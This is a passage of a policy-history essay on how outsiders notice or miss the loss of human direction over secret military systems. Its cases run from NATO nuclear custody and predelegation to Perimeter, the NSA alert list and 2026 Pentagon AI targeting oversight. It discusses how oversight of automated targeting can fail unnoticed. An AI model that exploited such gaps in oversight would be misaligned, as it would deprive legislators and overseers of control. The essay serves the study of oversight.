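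Seeing the bases mattered because the arrangements looked acceptable on paper. A military planner in Washington could point to an American at each site who met a definition of custodian, but a visitor on the runway could see how little separated an allied crew from a complete weapon. The members could also compare what they saw with the 1958 promise. Officials had told them that the bomb would be kept somewhere else, so they did not need to work out how much custody was enough.

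### A lock, and whoever had the number

The Eisenhower administration had refused to ask Congress to clarify the law. In December 1960 it told the committee that a bill on "joint possession" would limit American freedom of action. Holifield then asked the administration not to submit a nuclear agreement with Italy until the committee had finished its review, but Eisenhower submitted it anyway, three days before he left office.

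The committee had more success with Kennedy, who was already reviewing nuclear policy in Europe. In February 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, whose acting chairman had just toured the bases, put off carrying out Eisenhower's last order to distribute more weapons. Kennedy let most of that distribution go ahead in May, but held back the additional weapons for allied forces. Historians at the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) later suggested that the committee's report might have been decisive in the Pentagon's loss of control over nuclear weapons.

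Agnew suggested the most lasting remedy, an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. Allied soldiers who seized a bomb in a "Colonel's Revolt" would then be unable to set it off. The laboratories said they could build the device quickly. It became known as a permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number.

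Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who distinguished four purposes for such a lock. It could stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the existing equipment would work well against an individual and deter misuse by troops, but could not fully protect a weapon captured by an organized group, which might find a way around the lock.

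He offered five programs. The cheapest would have cost $2.9 million and covered only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at $23.4 million, which covered the weapons of both American and allied forces committed to NATO. Engineers would fit most bombs and longer-range missiles with a lock that needed a preset numerical code. On some older bombs, they would put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner estimated that the work would take until August 1964.

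The military had serious doubts about the locks. Lemnitzer told the committee that the United States could in effect disarm itself if a device were introduced too quickly and kept commanders from using their weapons. In a nuclear war, an explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, and communications would be unreliable at best. Committee members shared some of this concern. They wanted locks on weapons within reach of allied forces but objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships, where they saw a risk of delay and no benefit. The program went ahead anyway. An entry in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that by March 1963 it had the highest national priority.

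Wiesner also mentioned that inspecting a lock could reveal only so much, because any level of command could hold the combination. If circumstances required it, officials could give the combination to the American custodian beside the weapon, and control would return to what it had been before. An inspector could therefore find a lock on every bomb in Europe and still not know who could open one. He would have had to ask who held the combinations at the time, and perhaps ask again a week later.

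The committee did all this in private. Holifield assured Lemnitzer that it had issued no press release and had handled the matter "on a completely secret basis". But he was uneasy, because he thought the government was evading a law that most members of Congress believed it was following. The committee had noticed the change, won a remedy and improved security at the bases, but its members could not tell the colleagues whose 1958 votes had rested on the old assurance. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the trip, warned at the same session that local pressures could keep softening American custody until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

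### Permission in advance

While the committee was asking about allied pilots, a few American commanders held permission to start using nuclear weapons without asking the president.

Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons because a surprise attack on Washington could kill the president or cut his communications, and then nobody might be able to order a response. Soviet planners who expected this might also be more tempted to attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes how the policy developed. Eisenhower asked for a policy in March 1956 and approved the use of nuclear weapons for defense against bombers later that year. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic and European commands and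 of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles.

The instructions limited when commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own. According to a later release from the National Security Archive, a private research center in Washington, they could act alone mainly against military targets high in the air or at sea, such as approaching bombers. If the Soviets attacked American territory or forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president that he could without losing the forces under his command. If that failed, the head of the Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union after a Soviet strategic attack on the United States, and a commander overseas could use nuclear weapons on the forces attacking him but could not automatically extend the war to Soviet territory.

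These limits had a large gap. Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany and the president could not be reached, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

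Unlike the change in custody, predelegation was a decision about the whole arrangement, and Eisenhower made it carefully. He tightened the wording of drafts and sent a senior Pentagon official to make sure the commanders understood the instructions. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, still warned in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, worried afterward that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but he recommended updated instructions to President Johnson in March 1964, and Johnson approved them.

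Officials had good reason to keep the details from the Soviet Union, which could have used them to plan an attack. They also worried about allies. At a meeting in June 1958, Dulles predicted that word would leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

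### Who in Congress knew?

At least one senator, the Arizona Republican Barry Goldwater, seems to have known something about predelegation. He made public statements about it while running for president against Johnson in 1964. Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. On September 22 Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

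Goldwater's statements show that the secret was not perfectly kept, but they are weak evidence that oversight worked. The archive's account does not explain how he knew. He was a general in the Air Force Reserve as well as a senator, so he could have heard it from military friends. The published releases describe no briefing for Congress. When Goldwater spoke, voters had to decide whether to believe him or Johnson, the president he was running against, who had approved the instructions that March.

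The Joint Committee came close to the subject but, as far as its released papers show, never addressed it. In November 1960, within a year of Eisenhower's final approval, its staff drafted an outline for a study of civilian and military control. Under "Command and Control", the staff asked the right question, which was who would have authority to decide on releasing weapons. The outline survives with Ramey's paper.

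At the closed session in 1962, Lemnitzer gave members another clue when he said he did not want American forces to be unable to use their nuclear weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. This was almost the whole argument for predelegation. Holifield said he was glad to hear it and asked about improvements to the telephone system. Nobody in the released transcript asked what a commander could do if he lost contact with the president.

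Kennedy's aides were studying predelegation for defensive weapons as early as 1961, according to the Pentagon's custody history. That history was also top secret, so outsiders could not learn this from it. The historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to the instructions in 1983. By the time the government released documents in March 1998, defense specialists had assumed for years that some such authority existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The Clinton White House still declined to comment.

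The government released the text of the instructions only in April 2001, after an appeal by the archive, which had first asked for it in 1993. Even then, it kept parts classified, apparently because a defense official argued that they related to current war plans. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution, a former missile officer, indicated that predelegation had continued at least into the late 1980s.

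### False alarms and a faulty chip

The United States was also relying more heavily on computers to detect an attack. Outsiders got an unplanned look at that system in November 1979, when data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system and screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

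Newspapers carried the story the next day. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip twice put false reports of missiles into NORAD's messages, and bomber crews started their engines. Reporters soon learned of these alarms too.

Goldwater, by then back in the Senate, investigated with Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat. In October 1980 they reported to the Armed Services Committee that the system had produced 147 false indications in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. They found that the electronics had produced wrong information but people had judged it correctly. This is strong evidence that Congress and the press could examine a secret military computer system soon after it failed.

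The NORAD errors are much weaker evidence that outsiders could have seen a loss of human direction. NORAD's officers caught the errors because they had independent sensors and enough time to check them. If they had gradually stopped checking because the computers were nearly always right, that change would not have sent up fighters for outsiders to notice. The senators asked how well people were supervising the machinery only after a malfunction had drawn outside attention to it.

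### A Soviet bunker

The Soviet Union went further in preparing machines to help carry out a nuclear war. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and its links to the military command were dead, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast orders to the missiles below.

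By these accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided to leave people in the bunker. Those officers may not have had much real control. They might have refused, but they would have had only minutes to decide whether to help destroy a large part of the world. They would have had little to go on except the system's own readings, which they could hardly have checked.

Blair described Perimeter in the *New York Times* in October 1993, after talking to people who had worked on Soviet command systems. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and some insiders had begun to speak to foreigners. Accounts still differ about how automatic the system was. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had no independent legislature that could demand a briefing and no free press to publish a leak, so Perimeter provides little evidence about how well democratic scrutiny works. The system included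 rockets that the military had to test in flight, but a foreign government could watch one fly without knowing whose order it was meant to carry. Perimeter therefore does show how long officials can conceal an automated system, even one built around large hardware.

### Why did outsiders notice some changes and miss others?

Neither the level of classification nor the committee's legal rights explain the difference between custody and predelegation. Officials treated both as highly secret, and the committee got its report on custody only because it went looking. The duty to inform the committee covered the department's uses of atomic energy in general, so it arguably applied to both, although a president's lawyers might have said that it didn't cover his orders to commanders. Even where the committee had a clear legal claim to information, as with the alert arrangements, the department failed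 to report promptly.

In these cases, the gradual change was easier to notice than the single decision, though one might expect the opposite. Custody loosened over several years, while predelegation had an author, a date and a text. The gradual change in Europe was easier to catch partly because members could compare each new arrangement with the 1958 promise. Without that promise, they might have accepted each arrangement as a slight adjustment to the one before.

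A better explanation is that changes in custody had to happen in places a visitor could go. Somebody had to attach a bomb to a plane, where guards, mechanics and crews from several countries could see it. The false alarms also put aircraft in the air. Predelegation needed only a document and a few people to read it. It is hard to say whether the hardware or the number of witnesses mattered more, because a change that needs a lot of equipment usually needs a lot of people too. Perimeter suggests that hardware is not enough if no outsider can interpret it and no insider is free to explain it.

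The committee's suspicions also seem to have shaped what it looked for. Its members distrusted French and Italian politics and the security of Turkish bases, so they searched hard for weapons that had come under foreign control. Because they trusted American officers, they saw no need for locks on American ships and apparently did not press the question of what their own generals could do without the president. A legislature that examined only the AI of an enemy or an unreliable ally could make a similar mistake.

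All four cases involve secrets that eventually came out, so they probably make secrecy look weaker than it was. There may be other changes in nuclear control that no outsider has discovered.

The imaginary headquarters with its ten officers falls between the two main cases. Far more people could describe the growing queue than Eisenhower's instructions, but a visitor would see only officers at their screens, as before. The committee's experience in Europe suggests that an early, specific promise would help outsiders notice the change. If officials had told a legislature at the start that each recommendation would get about five minutes of an officer's time, an inspector with a stopwatch could compare that figure with the actual 29 seconds.

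## Do secret programs hide faults from the people who run them?

The members of Congress who toured NATO's bases in 1960 could see the problem for themselves, but outsiders rarely get that chance. They usually depend on someone inside a program who has noticed a fault and is willing to describe it. If secrecy also keeps insiders from noticing faults, briefings and leaks will not reveal them.

Organizations can hide faults from themselves even without official secrecy. A well-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

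The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records on the Challenger launch and found that the managers had followed the rules (*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, 1998). Many people had concluded that the managers broke the rules and concealed the danger. The boosters had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Each time, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it and classed the risk as acceptable, so they gradually got used to damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

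Vaughan also argues that nobody outside this small group stepped in because of structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure and its relationship with its regulators can keep people from understanding what goes on in other parts of it. Specialists use words that others don't follow, summaries leave things out, and senior people have too much to read. NASA had review panels to prevent this, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the panels relied on what each group told them and could challenge only what it presented. The engineers had data on temperature and booster damage for every launch but never plotted one against the other. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers did, and the connection was clear.

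NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan found the same problem in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA is a civilian agency that televises its launches, so structural secrecy doesn't require classification.

Classification can make faults harder for the people running a program to find. Even in an open organization, technicians who see something odd may not know whom to ask, but in a compartmentalized one they may know and be forbidden to ask. Secrecy also restricts testing to people with clearances, which would be a serious limit for AI, since few people specialize in its safety to begin with.

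### The green water at Oak Ridge

According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the American uranium program had required strict compartmentalization since 1940, two years before the Army took it over. By 1944 the policy had created a hazard at Oak Ridge, where the Army's plants were separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, described what happened at the Oak Ridge plant in a 1975 lecture, "Los Alamos from Below". The workers there did not know what they were making. The officers in charge knew that the purified uranium was for a bomb, and roughly how much a bomb would take. They never expected to have that much in the plant at one time, so they thought the plant was safe.

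Unlike the officers, the physicists at Los Alamos knew that a far smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction if it is dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. The radiation could kill anyone standing nearby, though there would be no atomic explosion.

Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, was worried about the plant's measurements of purity and persuaded the Army to let him visit. He saw workers moving a large container of green uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. Los Alamos then calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep in one place, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to review the operation. Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had told him to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the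 danger. The officers gave in, and Feynman explained neutrons to the engineers, who redesigned the plant to keep batches of uranium apart and used materials that absorb neutrons.

Feynman told this story thirty years later and was a very good storyteller, so he may have embellished some details. But it is easy to believe that the problem went unnoticed, because the people who could see the containers did not know the physics that the scientists in New Mexico knew. Segrè saw the problem within minutes of walking through the building.

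### The torpedo exploder that nobody tested

The US Navy developed its Mark 6 exploder in the 1920s and 1930s at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. A normal torpedo explodes when it hits the side of a ship. The Mark 6 was meant to detect a ship's magnetic field and set off the torpedo underneath the hull, where it would do much more damage. The Navy kept it so secret that submarine crews trained with an older exploder, and most captains learned of the new one only as war approached in 1941.

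Newport had tried the device against a real target only in 1926, when it fired two torpedoes at an old submarine and one failed to explode. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, captains began reporting that their torpedoes exploded too early or not at all. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the weapon, tended to blame the crews.

The torpedo had three faults, and each made the others harder to find. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger was unreliable, and its firing pin, which was meant to set it off on impact, often jammed when the torpedo struck a ship squarely. Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, discovered the first fault in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the height of the holes. The Pacific Fleet stopped using the magnetic trigger a year later. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa hit a crippled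 Japanese tanker with one torpedo after another that did not explode, and her captain took the last one home for inspection. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and identified the problem with the pin. By the time they had fixed it, the United States had been at war for almost two years, Japanese ships had escaped, and American crews had risked their lives in attacks that could not work.

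Secrecy was only part of the reason the Navy missed the torpedo's defects before the war. Torpedoes were also expensive, and the Navy had little money during the Depression. But Rowland and Boyd conclude in their 1953 official history of the Bureau of Ordnance that the measures meant to hide the exploder from enemies also hid its defects from the officials who imposed them. Wartime tests later exposed defects by firing torpedoes into a net and at a cliff, both of which would have been available before the war.

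### What Chernobyl's operators didn't know

On November 30, 1975, operators at a nuclear power station near Leningrad were bringing a reactor back up to power when part of its core overheated. A fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped from the plant. The reactor was an RBMK, the type the Soviet Union later built at Chernobyl.

INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a review of this accident by Soviet investigators. The accident had revealed dangerous features of the design, especially the reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam. Soviet specialists recommended changes, but the authorities made some of them slowly or not at all. The operators at other RBMK stations never got a proper explanation of what had happened.

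In 1983, tests at two reactors, one of them Chernobyl's Unit 4, revealed another fault. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, but because of how these were built, inserting them from their highest position could briefly increase power in the lower part of the core. The designers told other organizations about the effect, but the operating instructions didn't make the danger clear.

During a test on April 26, 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 withdrew nearly all the control rods. They then pressed the emergency shutdown button, which they had no reason to think could make things worse. The rods it inserted probably contributed to the power surge that destroyed the reactor. In 1986 the advisory group, relying on what Soviet officials told it, put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken some rules. INSAG-7 later shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design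 and to the failure to pass on what earlier incidents had revealed.

The Mark 6 had faults that its makers did not understand. At Chernobyl, some specialists knew enough about the danger to have warned the operators. Secrecy can't explain the whole failure, because a poor attitude to safety and pressure to produce electricity also contributed. Still, an independent investigator who interviewed the operators before the accident would have found them sincerely confident in a shutdown system that could fail.

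### A computer list that broke the court's rules

The closest comparison with AI drift is a secret program at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. For more than two years, an automated system in the program broke rules a court had set, while the agency assured the court that the system was following them.

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews national security surveillance in secret, authorized the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone had said. Nearly all of them concerned people the FBI was not investigating, so the court allowed the collection only under strict conditions. Before searching the records for a number's contacts, the NSA needed "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to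 a specified terrorist group.

The agency also kept an "alert list" of telephone numbers. Each day, a computer compared incoming records with the list and notified analysts of matches. The NSA told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that every number on the list had met the required standard. The court's *Order* (2009) shows that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list on January 15, 2009, had. The NSA had been comparing thousands of unapproved numbers with the records every day, almost from the beginning.

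The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains how this happened. It comes with a sworn declaration from the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander. Both documents defend the agency, but they are detailed and often embarrassing to it.

The trouble began with the phrase "archived data" in the court's restriction on access. At the NSA, the phrase normally meant data already stored in the databases its analysts used, so the staff who designed the alert list believed that the restriction did not cover records that were still arriving. They divided the list into approved and unapproved numbers. A match with an approved number could set off an automatic search of the stored records, while a match with an unapproved one only alerted an analyst that the number might be worth a closer look. The agency's lawyers approved these procedures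 on May 25, 2006, the day after the court's first order.

That August, another NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first report to the court and mistakenly wrote that all the numbers on the list had met the standard. He emailed the draft to colleagues and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operations side knew the list had two parts, but thought the lawyers' description was legally correct. Nobody fixed the mistake, and the NSA repeated it in every report until December 2008.

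The NSA's reports even misstated how many telephone numbers were on the alert list. The agency told the court that the list held 27,090 in November 2008, but it had taken this figure from a separate list of approved numbers. Anyone who compared the report with the real alert list would have found a difference of roughly 9,000.

Alexander named eleven people at the NSA who, before the error was discovered, knew or may have known that the computer was using unapproved numbers. Five of them were on the distribution list for the reports to the court. He pointed out, plausibly, that they might not have read the reports. The NSA could have found the error if one person had compared a report with what the system actually did.

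Several offices were responsible for checking the program. In April 2006 the NSA's inspector general suggested that the court's order spell out how the alert process worked, but the staff running the program did not adopt the suggestion. When he studied the program later that year, he focused on searches of the stored records, because staff had indicated that the numbers on the alert list were approved. Overseers and program staff met every month until January 2008, when managers decided the meetings were no longer necessary. Justice Department officials attended at least eight oversight sessions, and the NSA found no sign that anybody had raised the subject of the alert list.

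The error came out on January 9, 2009, during another briefing for the Justice Department. Department officials asked about the alert list, and someone from the NSA's operations side described it. The officials realized that the description did not match the reports to the court and emailed the NSA the same day to check. The NSA confirmed their concern on January 14, and the department told the court the next day.

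As with the custody of nuclear weapons in Europe, outsiders found the problem by comparing practice with a promise. But a clear written promise was not enough, because the court had one from the start and still received reports for more than two years that repeated it instead of describing how the system worked.

The NSA then had trouble fixing the system. According to its own review (NSA, 2009), staff replaced the alert list with about 27,000 numbers that agency records marked as approved. Around 600 of these were American numbers that had never received the required legal review, and 46 of those triggered alerts. The agency shut the process down on January 24.

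By then the court knew about other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the telephone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The analysts did not know they were searching those records. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to confirm they wanted access. But one analyst failed to install the new version, and two others later made hundreds more improper searches. Another tool combined results from the restricted records with results from other collections without labeling their source.

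Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had been broken so often that this critical part of the program "has never functioned effectively". The government had admitted that in 2006 no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, and Walton saw no sign that this had changed. He concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with enough certainty whether the agency was obeying the rules. He let it keep collecting records because the government insisted they were vital to national security, but he barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each request or there was an immediate threat to someone's life.

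The NSA checked 248 parts of the system against 93 requirements and found nine more areas of concern. It blamed the problems mainly on a lack of shared understanding among the people responsible for operations, technology, law and oversight. For example, its compliance office had never audited one database because it did not know the database existed. When the office examined a sample of past searches there, it found nothing improper.

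Even this review did not catch everything. The NSA reported several more instances of mishandled data that September, according to a case summary by Homan and Kincaid (2014).

A bank or a hospital could make many of the same mistakes with a complicated computer system. The NSA's engineers and lawyers were allowed to talk to each other, and Alexander found no evidence that anyone had tried to mislead the court or the overseers. But secrecy kept out people who might have noticed the mistakes sooner. The court heard only from the government, with no opposing lawyer to question its account. Telephone customers could not complain about a search they had never heard of, and independent engineers could not examine the system. The government did not publish the NSA's review until September 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had disclosed the program.

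The direct harm was also limited, as far as the NSA could tell. It found no case in which it had searched the stored records using an unapproved number and sent the results to another agency. But the court had relied on safeguards that did not work when it authorized a huge collection of Americans' records, and it could not correct them because it did not know they were failing.

The alert list case is evidence that capable officials can honestly assure a court for years that an automated system is following its rules when it isn't. It doesn't show an AI system making its own decisions, because the alert list did what its designers had built it to do and people still decided which leads to pursue. The court could set limits on the system and order the NSA to stop using it, but it couldn't judge what the system was doing, and that judgment is also part of human direction. The alert list was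 simple enough for a lawyer to understand in an afternoon, unlike an AI system that drew on thousands of sources and changed with every update.

### How Britain found out that its bombers were missing

These four cases are a biased sample, because historians have less to write about when a secret program finds and fixes its own faults. In one well-documented exception, the British government learned from a secret study in August 1941 that most of its bombers were not getting anywhere near their targets.

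The Royal Air Force was bombing Germany at night, and its crews reported a good deal of success. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted these reports. He asked David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's offices, to examine more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken in June and July as they released their bombs. Butt compared the ground in each picture with the crew's assigned target.

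He counted a bomber as having reached its target if it came within five miles. Even by this very generous standard, only one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had done so. Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial center, where smoke and haze made it hard to see, the figure was one in ten. About a third of the bombers sent out had not claimed to reach the target at all, so the results for the whole force were worse.

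The head of Bomber Command, Sir Richard Peirse, did not believe the figures. Some doubt was reasonable, since the photographs covered only a small share of the flights and the weather had been poor. But Churchill told the chief of the air staff that the report needed urgent attention.

Butt succeeded partly because the cameras gave him evidence that did not depend on the crews' opinions. Most crews were honest, but they were flying under fire in the dark over a blacked-out country, and many sincerely thought they had found the right town. The NSA's overseers had no evidence comparable to the photographs, or at least did not look for any, and relied heavily on what the staff told them.

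Butt also didn't work for Bomber Command, so its commanders couldn't choose his questions or suppress his findings. Cherwell could take the report directly to the prime minister, and the measure was simple enough for a minister who knew nothing about navigation to understand. A government could arrange something similar for the imaginary headquarters with its ten officers without telling the enemy anything. It could give an examiner from another department the computer's record of how long each officer spent on each recommendation.

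Butt's report strengthened the case for better navigation equipment, which the air force began to use widely in 1942. It also strengthened the argument that crews who could not find a factory should aim at larger targets. In February 1942 the government ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, which in practice meant bombing city centres. The report had shown ministers that the old policy was failing, but the public could not see its figures during the war or use them to judge the new policy.

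## What can legislatures see of military AI?

A member of Congress in 2026 has much stronger legal rights to information about secret weapons than Representative Albert Engel had in 1945. Engel had to threaten a public fight to get a table of road and housing costs. His successors receive regular reports on autonomous weapons and advance notice of new secret programs. But most of these reports are about weapons and money, and AI is more likely to slip from human direction in the software that recommends what to attack.

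### What the Pentagon has to report

Money is the easiest thing for Congress to follow. At a public hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, read out the Pentagon's budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon wanted $55 billion for the group in 2027, more than 240 times the $225 million it had for fiscal year 2026. The request named the group, whereas officials in 1944 hid funding for the atomic bomb under "expediting production".

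Congress can still learn little from a budget about whether people or software make the decisions. The budget lists what the Pentagon wants to buy, and a commander may not need to buy anything to let his software do more of the work.

Some programs are too secret for the ordinary budget documents. Section 119 of Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, requires the defense secretary to report every year on special access programs to the committees that authorize and fund the military. The report must describe each program and give its cost. The secretary also can't start a new program until 30 days after notifying the committees.

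The secretary can waive the normal report if he decides that reporting would harm national security. He then has to inform only the chair and senior minority member of each of the four full committees, which is eight people in a Congress of 535. The Manhattan Project's leaders briefed seven members. The modern rule is better because it is a legal duty and always includes both parties, but the eight, like Speaker Rayburn before them, can't ask an independent expert whether what they have heard makes sense.

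The main document on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012, revised in January 2023. It defines these weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 version as part of a commitment to being a "transparent global leader". That October, the department was saying little about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, as the title of DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) indicates.

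Congress has since required more information. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires regular reports, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and the 2026 act also requires notice of waivers. Committees can therefore see which autonomous weapons officials have approved and where they waived the usual review, without waiting for a complaint.

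### Software that recommends a target

Those reports could all be accurate and still leave out the imaginary headquarters with its ten officers. A person there approves each action, so the software is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, and the Pentagon would have nothing to report even if the queue grew tenfold.

Specialists disagree about which systems the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update and says there is no basic agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could bring targeting software under the directive's reviews, along with a great deal of ordinary software, because maps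 and radio networks are part of the sequence too. Reviewers would then have to decide which software mattered.

Even for the weapons it covers, the directive is vague about how much human judgment it requires. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive made clear what level is appropriate or who would decide. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon and did not cover science and technology work.

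There are reasonable arguments for leaving the standard flexible. A ship's defenses against incoming missiles have seconds to respond, while planners may have days to choose a bridge to bomb, so one fixed review time wouldn't suit both. But members of Congress can't easily tell whether human judgment has fallen below an appropriate level if nobody has said what that level is. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had an advantage because it could check a specific promise about where the bombs would be.

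The directive is also due to change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had told Ernst in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited the lessons of the war with Iran and the planned Golden Dome missile defense, which might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The deadline was September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

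Revising the standard every year makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it could make drift harder to see. If officials loosen the standard a little each year and then report that they are meeting it, each report will be true. To notice the loosening, a committee would have to compare every later version with the 2023 text.

The memorandum also replaced a 2024 directive from President Biden and its accompanying guidance, which required national security agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact uses of AI. It calls for a new governance policy with its own reporting requirements, and for a classified annex. Where it specifies who should receive a report, it names White House officials and agency heads, not Congress. The older laws still apply, so the defense committees should at least hear about a change to Directive 3000.09.

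A week after Trump signed the new directive, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions with a two-week deadline for answers (Gallego, 2026). He asked, for example, how the directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and whether the autonomous warfare group had its own staff working on civilian harm. He did not ask how many recommendations officers were reviewing or how long they spent on each, so a full reply could have left out both.

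Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress in committee, but in late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include safeguards in the 2027 defense act.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. That May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that AI-enabled systems had helped American forces strike "more than 13,000 targets in 38 days". He mentioned the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that several US commands use. "What once took days now takes seconds," he said, according to IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul*.

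Stanley offered the number as an achievement, though a government might be expected to keep it secret. It works out to about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Because many teams work at once, the rate is almost no guide to how long anyone spent on a target. If 500 people each worked eight hours a day checking targets, they would have nearly twelve hours of combined working time for each one, while 50 people would have about 70 minutes. The total also excludes any targets that officers rejected, so it can't show how often they disagreed with the software.

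The phrase about seconds is just as hard to interpret. Stanley may have meant that a computer now sorts images in seconds, which may give officers more time to check the results, or that the whole decision takes seconds, which would leave them hardly any.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under twelve. American military investigators concluded that US forces had probably carried out the strike. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in September, when Military Times covered a congressional hearing on military AI.

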